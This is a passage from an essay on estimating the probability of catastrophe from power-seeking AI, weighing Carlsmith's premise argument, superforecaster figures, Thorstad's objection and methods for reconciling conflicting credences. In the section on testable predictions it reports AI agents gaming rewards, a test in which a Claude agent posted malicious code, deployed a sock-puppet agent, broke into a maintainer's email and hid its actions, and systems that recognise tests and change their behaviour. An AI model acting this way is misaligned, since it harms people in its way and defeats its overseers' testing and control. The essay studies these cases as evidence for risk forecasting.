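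Multiplying the credences is correct only if each one really does assume that the earlier premises are true, and people find that hard to imagine. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI. In a careless world, premise 4 has a probability of 0.9 and premise 5 a probability of 0.7. In a careful world, the figures are 0.4 and 0.1. The averages are 0.65 and 0.40, the same as Carlsmith's credences. But if premise 4 turns out to be true, the world is probably careless, which makes premise 5 more likely:

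P(5 given 4) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.52

Someone who overlooked this and used 0.40 would put the conditional risk at 7.9% instead of 10.2%.

People are also reluctant to state very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to lower the product. Ten premises at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He restated his own argument in three premises, with credences of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

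Vague terms such as "much harder" and "attractive to use" can cause false disagreements, as "doom" does. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess those premises, one gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose each of the five conditional credences has a typical error of 0.2 in its natural logarithm, or about 20%. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the product has a typical error of √5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.45, a factor of 1.6. If they all go in the same direction, as they might for someone who is pessimistic about AI, the error is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, a factor of 2.7.

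When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for all the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If that is a 90% range, the logarithm of the probability has a standard deviation of 1.1, close to the illustrative error of 1.0 for P(D given T). His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. This variation is noise, and any bias would be a further source of error.

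Leaving out routes to catastrophe, neglecting dependence between premises and using long chains of premises all make the product too low. Carlsmith said it might also be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. Nobody has measured these effects, so the forecaster can't tell whether they justify raising or lowering the 0.25.

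### Allowing for an unsound argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's credence in the catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

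Suppose the forecaster gives the argument about AI even odds of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.02 without it. Then

P(D given T) = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.135

Multiplying by P(T) = 0.80 gives 0.108. The forecaster's direct estimate was 0.05, so the gap has shrunk from a factor of four to about two. Much of the original conflict came from treating the argument's result as a credence without allowing for flaws in the argument.

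An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk in the second case shouldn't automatically be zero. It could even be higher than 0.25. If the argument's main flaw were too much faith in safety testing, the forecaster might put the risk in the second case at 0.40, and doubts about the argument would raise the overall estimate to 0.325.

Ord and colleagues note that the formula matters most for very small probabilities, because even a slight chance of error can outweigh them. A stated risk of 10% might become only 10.001%. The formula matters for the forecaster because the argument is so likely to be flawed. Ord and colleagues divide the chance of a flaw between the theory, the model built on it and the calculation. Here the theory is that advanced AI will pursue goals for which power is useful, the model is the list of premises, and the calculation is a short multiplication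 that anyone can check. Suppose a forecaster thinks the theory is 60% likely to be adequate, the model 85% likely if the theory is, and the calculation 99% likely if both are. The whole argument then has about a 50% chance of being adequate.

If the 0.02 comes from a gut feeling about AI, the forecaster's overall judgment influences both P(D given T) and P(D), and a weighted correction that treats them as independent will count that judgment twice. A figure based on something else, such as how often fears about earlier technologies came true, would avoid the double counting.

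### What disagreement shows

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of 7.9, so whatever credence the shared evidence supports, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of at least 2.8 (the square root of 7.9).

The gap doesn't show which process is at fault, since nobody knows how each participant reached their figure. The Good Judgment exercise is more informative because the superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises one at a time. These are their medians from May 2023:

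| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2. Incentives | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, including the premise that safe AI systems would be hard to build. Their lower overall probability comes entirely from the last three, for which Carlsmith's product is 49 times theirs. Premise 6 is partly an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, but the ratio is still 21 without it. So most of the disagreement is about whether people would contain dangerous AI systems.

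The superforecasters' figures also conflict. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when they estimated the probability of all six premises directly, the median was 1%. This gap may be partly due to the use of medians, because the product of a group's medians need not equal its median direct estimate, even if every member is coherent. In the forecaster's case, the argument gives the higher figure. In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. Their direct estimate of 1% implies a conditional risk of about 1.3%. The later date and the different definition of the AI may explain some of that difference.

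Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how much to defer to them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar stalemate between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point out of 20.

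The two groups were much closer on the probability that a broader set of AI risks would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. They may therefore have disagreed partly about how soon AI would do serious harm and how bad it would be.

Persistent disagreement is a reason to assign a large error to P(D given T). But Carlsmith and the superforecasters started from the same six premises and reached different totals because they assigned those premises different probabilities, so their disagreement is not evidence of a mistake in the reasoning that connects the premises.

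### Predictions that people can test

The best reason to take conceptual arguments seriously is that people can test parts of them before any catastrophe. Unlike a gut feeling of 5%, which implies nothing about next year's AI systems, the reasoning behind premises 3 and 4 implies that AI systems will find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted, learn goals that fail in new situations, and deceive people when it helps them reach a goal.

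*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples of the first two effects that researchers observed years ago in simple systems. One AI agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. These results support premise 3 by showing that a system can do well in training without having the intended goal.

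A more worrying example comes from a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a maintainer of the software got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

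This case supports the mechanism behind premise 4. The agent sought access and influence because they were useful for its task, and it treated a person as an obstacle. But any damage was far below the premise's $1 trillion threshold. The case also fits Carlsmith's expectation of early warnings, because a safety test revealed the behaviour. That expectation is one of his reasons for not putting premise 4 higher than 0.65.

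*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says the argument also requires that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. His claim supports premise 3, because a dangerous system that behaves well in tests will look attractive to use. It also undermines one of Carlsmith's reasons for giving that premise a probability of only 0.40, which was that ordinary testing would catch many problems.

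A system that recognises a test might also behave worse than it would in normal use, for instance by playing the villain in an obviously staged story. Researchers sometimes design tests to produce striking behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that a well-known blackmail exercise was meant to get results "visceral enough to land with people". Such an exercise can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it isn't designed to measure how often the model would attempt it in ordinary work.

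### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual case for premises 3 and 4 falls short. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
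- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems would try to overthrow humanity, which doesn't follow from the claim that power would help them achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI system with slightly wrong goals, such as an excessive fondness for people drinking green tea, need not try to overthrow anyone. Thorstad says that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require.

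He also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which others have used as formal support for instrumental convergence. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or choose among four other final states. If five different values are assigned to these outcomes in every possible order, shutdown comes out best in only a fifth of the orders, so "most" sets of values favour avoiding it.

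Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, in which the agent only counts sheep. If there are 20 of these, a harmless state comes first in 20 of every 24 possible rankings of the states. If the counting argument is right, designers could make AI safe just by adding harmless options. If a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in 20 ways is much like shutting down, we can learn little about what it will do from the number of options. Training also doesn't pick values at random. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make that person a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming one.

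Thorstad's evidence from language models is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. That counts slightly against premise 3, because it suggests that developers no longer need to spell out every moral limit. But a model can say the right thing and do something else. The Claude agent deceived a software maintainer, though it would probably have condemned doing so if asked.

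The objection also has a limited effect on the probability. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish the strong claim about power, but Carlsmith didn't treat it as established, since he gave premise 3 only 0.40. Anyone who finds Thorstad persuasive should lower that figure, perhaps to 0.20, which would halve the conditional risk from 7.9% to 4.0%. They shouldn't also halve his credence in premise 4 on the same grounds, because it already assumes that premise 3 is true. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether people would use such systems and limit the damage.

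### Christiano's warning

Christiano's own estimate is much higher. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

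These figures combine a timeline with a conditional risk. Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% risk of takeover implies a risk of at least 0.10 ÷ 0.33 = 0.30 given superintelligence. It is probably higher, because the 10% allows for a slowdown and the one in three doesn't. He thought the risk without a slowdown was significantly above 10%.

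Christiano's reasons divide in the same way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, along with METR's finding about Anthropic, helped change his view. These are evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive. He expects such AI to be dangerous because training rewards high scores rather than real helpfulness, and because models are learning to game the grading. He also thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A forecaster who already extrapolates a fast trend should therefore not raise P(D given T) just because Christiano's overall figure is high.

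Christiano knows the training methods well, but that knowledge is not a track record of predicting takeovers correctly. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Christiano could agree with that finding, because he was talking about systems that might exist a year later.

### Confirming a mechanism without confirming a number

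Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views of AI. P(D given T) is 0.05 on the low-risk view and 0.45 on the high-risk view, so the average is 0.25. Researchers then test whether a model will deceive a person to complete a task. The probability that it will is 0.9 on the high-risk view and 0.6 on the low-risk view, because many people who expect AI to stay under control still expect it to cheat sometimes.

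| Result of the test | Probability of the result | Credence in the high-risk view afterwards | P(D given T) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the person | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| The model does not | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The successful prediction raises the risk estimate by only four percentage points because it was likely under both views. A failed prediction would have lowered the estimate by twelve. Experiments on deception can therefore confirm that the argument describes a real mechanism and still leave the forecaster's estimate close to its original value. To change the estimate more, researchers would need a test for which the two views give more sharply different predictions, such as one that measures how often deception continues after developers have trained against it.

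Experiments on AI systems also can't settle most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Even if researchers proved premises 3 and 4, Carlsmith's figures would imply a 32% chance that humanity permanently loses power once APS systems are possible, while the superforecasters' figures would imply 4.5%. The remaining gap comes mainly from premise 5, which is as much about governments and companies as about AI. The most relevant evidence on that premise is how those institutions respond to serious incidents, including whether they withdraw a profitable system after it has done harm.

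## Ranking the two processes and acting on an uncertain ranking

Trend extrapolation and conceptual argument both start from something people can check and end in a guess nobody has been able to check. The table compares them part by part for the forecaster's P(T) = 0.80 and P(D given T) = 0.25.

| Part | Timeline from a trend | Catastrophe probability from an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Benchmark scores | Premises about goals, incentives and training |
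| Method | Fit a curve and extend it | Give each premise a probability and multiply |
| Link to the outcome | A guess at the score that amounts to outperforming experts | A guess at whether people would contain dangerous systems |
| Feedback | New scores every few months | Tests of the mechanism, but not of the probability |
| Record | Usually right to within months over a year or two | None for the conclusion |
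| Effect of an error | Small, if the AI arrives well before 2040 | Large, because the premises multiply |

The main reason to rank the timeline higher is that people who extend trends soon find out when they are wrong. *AI 2027* also allows a rough comparison, because it predicted both what AI would do and how people would respond. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the measurable quantities were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the actual gap was about seven. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and the forecasters' biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. One scenario is weak evidence, and the forecasters suspect that they chose a poor measure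 of prominence. Still, P(D given T) depends heavily on how governments, companies and the public respond, and the worst errors were about such responses.

Arithmetic gives another reason to rank the timeline estimate as more reliable. No probability exceeds 1, so its credence of 0.80 can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, while a credence of 0.25 can be too low by a factor of four. The 0.80 is far too high only if progress will probably stall or be stopped for many years.

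However, the step from the curve to the ability is conceptual. No benchmark measures whether AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, so someone has to reason about what such work requires. In the AI Futures Project's April update, for example, Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon because a new model had impressed him. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) goes further and argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than factual ones about the technology. If so, two people can agree on all the benchmark data and still hold very different timelines.

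This objection weakens a prediction of a specific year more than it weakens P(T), the probability that the AI arrives by 2040. The timeline therefore ranks higher than the argument in the forecaster's case, though a prediction of a specific year may be no more reliable than the argument.

### Armstrong's opposite ranking

Stuart Armstrong, lead author of the 2014 study of AI predictions, ranked the two the other way. In 2013, an article in Wired UK reported that his research suggested philosophers predict AI more accurately than computer scientists do. When a reader asked whether this was right, Armstrong replied in a comment under the forum post *Journalist's piece about predicting AI*. He would have said there were "some pretty good philosophical arguments about AI", such as Omohundro's, while timeline predictions seemed "uniformly ungrounded". He added that he wouldn't call a generic philosophical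 argument good, and mentioned the many attempts to use Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to show that AI is impossible. The article quoted his own timeline as "sometime in the next five to 80 years".

Forecasts of AI timelines have improved since then. The dates that Armstrong and colleagues collected came mostly from expert judgment, and the best trend available, Moore's law, was about computer chips rather than what AI could do. Forecasters can now extrapolate trends in AI performance and check within months whether those trends have held.

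Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished goals that people can reach by grind, meaning steady work and resources, from goals that need new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knew how to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then unsolved. A trend is a good guide to when AI will arrive only if the remaining work is mostly grind. Years of fairly steady benchmark gains support the view that it is, although the introduction of reasoning models, which more than doubled the pace on Epoch's index, looks more like an insight.

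The other half of Armstrong's ranking has aged differently, because he and his co-authors credited Omohundro with showing what AI systems *could* do, rather than what they probably *would* do. They compared Omohundro's account to supply and demand curves, which simplify how people behave but are useful because they show where a real case departs from the simple one. An argument can be excellent in this way without supporting any particular probability. One can therefore agree with Armstrong about the arguments and timelines of 2013 and still trust a 2026 trend more than a number drawn from an argument.

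### Argument against overall judgment

The contrast between trends and arguments matters less to the forecaster than it seems to. The weighted correction gave a risk of 0.066, using typical errors of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5 in the logarithms of P(T) (the timeline), P(D given T) (the argument) and P(D). If the forecaster swaps the first two errors, the risk is still 0.066, because the share of the gap that falls on P(D) depends only on its own variance and the total, and the swap changes neither. The swap only moves most of the correction from the argument to the timeline.

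The risk does depend on how reliable overall judgment, which produced the 0.05, is compared with the other two processes. The timeline is probably the most reliable of the three, so what matters is whether overall judgment is more reliable than the argument.

Overall judgment can include considerations that the argument omits, and the way an argument is framed can affect its result. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's premises treat safety as the default and list what has to go wrong, which may push estimates down. One could instead list what has to go right. If a safe outcome needs five things, each 95% likely given the ones before, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Someone who accepts all five of those figures might also accept Carlsmith's credences for the five premises after the one about timelines, even though those credences multiply to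 only 7.9%.

On the other hand, overall judgment has no steps for a critic to check and yields no predictions about next year's systems. The public's direct estimates of extinction risk also shifted by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed the format and the examples.

Overall judgment can give a higher estimate of risk than argument does. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises had the opposite conflict from the forecaster's, with a direct estimate about five times the product of their medians. Because of worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, the survey asked them whether their two figures differed and in which direction, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects to Carlsmith's 5% because it implies 95% confidence that there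 will be no AI disaster. To the commenter, the world simply looked like one where the disaster happens.

Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to learn from such conflicts before the outcome is known. His group's original model predicted a superhuman coder, an AI slightly more capable than the Automated Coder, by December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and gave a median of 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that his own date looked better, which would count in favour of overall judgment. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher, an even more advanced system, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was closer than Lifland's.

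People's rankings of the processes also tend to match their conclusions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a study that compared people worried about AI with sceptics. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt their usefulness. Either group may have been right, but neither can use its preference for certain arguments as neutral evidence about which process is better.

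Treating overall judgment and the argument as about equally unreliable is easier to defend than giving them errors of 0.5 and 1.0. Those errors imply that overall judgment is twice as accurate as the argument, which nothing above shows.

### What the ranking is worth

The table shows the weighted correction under four assumptions about the errors, which it lists in the order P(T), P(D given T), P(D).

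| Assumption | Errors | P(T) | P(D given T) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument worst | 0.1, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Timeline worst | 1.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.066 |
| Overall judgment worst | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.791 | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| Argument and overall judgment tied | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.795 | 0.125 | 0.100 |

Swapping the errors assigned to the argument and to overall judgment more than doubles the estimated risk. If the two errors are equal, the estimate is close to 0.10, the geometric mean of the stated 0.05 and the implied 0.20. This estimate is also less sensitive to correlation between the errors than the other estimates are. A correlation of 0.8 halved the estimate when the argument was the least reliable process, but it lowers the equal-error estimate only from 0.100 to 0.098.

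The least-reliable-process rule has no setting for a tie. A forecaster who is unsure of the ranking can still use it by working out the answer under each ranking and averaging. If the forecaster is 60% confident that the argument is the weaker process and 40% confident that overall judgment is, then

P(D) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11

The credence in the timeline stays at 0.80, so P(D given T) becomes 0.11 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.14. Both disputed credences have changed a lot, although the rule was appealing because it changes only one. Averaging the weighted corrections in the same proportions gives 0.6 × 0.066 + 0.4 × 0.150, or about 0.10.

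Acting only on the likelier ranking is simpler than averaging, but it can lead to a different decision. Suppose a government will pay for an expensive safeguard only if the risk is above 10%. A forecaster who is 60% confident that the argument is weaker, but acts as if certain, reports 5%, and the government does nothing. The average of 11% would have justified the safeguard. The forecaster would have to be more than two thirds confident that the argument is weaker for the average to fall below 10%. Each additional ten points of confidence lowers the average by 1.5 percentage points.

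### When the gap is too large for the stated errors

Someone who trusts both disputed processes might claim errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The gap between the credences would then typically be about √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.44. The actual gap is 1.386, 3.2 times as large. If the errors were normally distributed and independent, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 700, so at least one of the stated errors is almost certainly too small.

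We can't tell from the gap which process's error is understated. Raising either error alone to 1.35 makes the gap equally unremarkable, but the corrected risk is 5.3% if the argument's error is raised and 18.6% if the error of overall judgment is raised.

Physicists often have this problem. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particle masses, lifetimes and other properties, averages results from different laboratories by weighted least squares, and sometimes the results are further apart than their stated errors allow. The group reasons that at least one laboratory has probably understated its error. Since it doesn't know which, it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor:

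S = √(χ² ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the number of measurements, and χ² is calculated by dividing each measurement's squared distance from the average by its squared error, then adding the results. If the stated errors are right, χ² should be about N − 1, which makes S about 1. The method goes back almost a century to a proposal by Birge, according to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024).

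For the forecaster's single gap, S is 3.2, the ratio of the actual gap to its typical size. Multiplying every error by 3.2 doesn't change each credence's share of the correction, so the corrected risk stays at 9.6%, but its 90% range widens from 7–14% to 3–30%. The Particle Data Group points out that when two results with similar errors are very far apart, the enlarged error is about half the distance between them. The same is true here, where one enlarged error on either side of 9.6% gives a range of 4.8% to 19%, close to the two figures the forecaster started with.

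The common factor is a convention for dealing with ignorance, and nothing in the data supports it over the alternatives. When the conflict is very large, the group may decline to publish an average, much as a forecaster could leave the conflict open and report a range of 5% to 20%. The group also sometimes drops a measurement that clearly disagrees with others that seem more reliable, which is close to what the least-reliable-process rule does. It admits that its criterion for "more reliable" can be quite subjective. Dropping a measurement is also risky because, as the group acknowledges, the outlier is sometimes correct and the main body of data wrong. The group cites a study by Taylor, who concluded that the choice of averaging procedure matters less than which data to include.

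Physicists can wait for a better experiment. A forecaster who widens the error bars has a range that reflects the uncertainty, but the decision may be due before a new measurement narrows it.

### Discounting a credence without replacing it

A forecaster who distrusts the argument might prefer to give it less weight without putting another number in its place. Lohn describes a way to do this with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In his example, an expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and admits no ignorance has the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers the expert 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance:

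[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Lohn calls the first number, 0.06, Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The forecaster's timeline and argument also multiply to a 20% risk, so the same triplet would describe that estimate if it were 30% reliable. If overall judgment is also 30% reliable, its 0.05 becomes [0.015, 0.285, 0.7], with a range from 0.015 to 0.715. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the estimates no longer contradict each other.

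Discounting avoids the common error of treating a bad argument for catastrophe as evidence of safety. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has 80% Belief in his guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable isn't evidence either way.

The triplet doesn't determine a probability, which is a problem when someone has to act on it. Lohn's conversion divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20, the same figure as before the discount. A forecaster who falls back on the overall judgment of 0.05 wherever the argument is unreliable gets 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095. One who falls back on even odds gets 0.41. The forecaster still has to choose between the processes when deciding what probability to apply to the 0.7.

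Dempster's rule, one method Lohn covers for combining the two triplets, multiplies the numbers in every pairing, discards the pairings that contradict each other and rescales the rest. For the two discounted triplets, it gives a Belief of about 0.05 and a Plausibility of about 0.55. Without the discount, 0.20 and 0.05 would combine to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.76), or 1.3%, which is lower than either. That makes sense if two independent sources have each found strong evidence of safety, but the forecaster probably drew on many of the same considerations for both the argument and the overall judgment. For sources that have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead.

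He acknowledges that different rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that the reliability figures are themselves attempts to quantify something unknowable. His main aim is to communicate risk better, and the triplet is useful for that. A minister who hears "6% to 76%" learns how little anyone knows, which they wouldn't learn from hearing "20%". The triplet is less useful than the weighted correction for settling the forecaster's conflict.

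### Replacing one weak credence with the consequence of others

A critic could object that the rule discards one weak credence only to install the consequence of others that are nearly as weak. If the forecaster replaces P(D given T) with P(D) ÷ P(T), the new figure inherits the errors of both. Whether that is an improvement depends on the sizes of the errors, assuming they are independent:

| Errors in P(T), P(D given T), P(D) | Error in P(D given T) before | Error after replacement |
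|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the critic is right that the argument is the least reliable process, and the forecaster ranks it correctly, but following the rule still makes the credence worse. Replacing a credence helps only if its error variance is larger than the combined error variances of the others. If the other two credences have errors of 0.1 and 0.5, the argument's error has to exceed 0.51.

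The rule is defensible because the forecaster can't keep all three credences, and replacing either of the other two would be worse than replacing the one the rule selects. In the last row, replacing P(D) would raise its error from 0.50 to 0.72, and replacing P(T) would raise its error from 0.40 to 0.78. If the ranking is correct, the rule always selects the single repair that adds the least error or removes the most. Leaving the contradiction alone is no safer, because a government with a 10% threshold would get one answer from the 0.05 and the opposite answer from the 0.20.

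That defends the rule only against other ways of revising a single credence. The weighted correction reduces all three of the same errors, from 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.36, 0.44 and 0.41. The objection is therefore a good reason to spread the correction when no process is clearly the worst, as seems to be the case with the argument and overall judgment.
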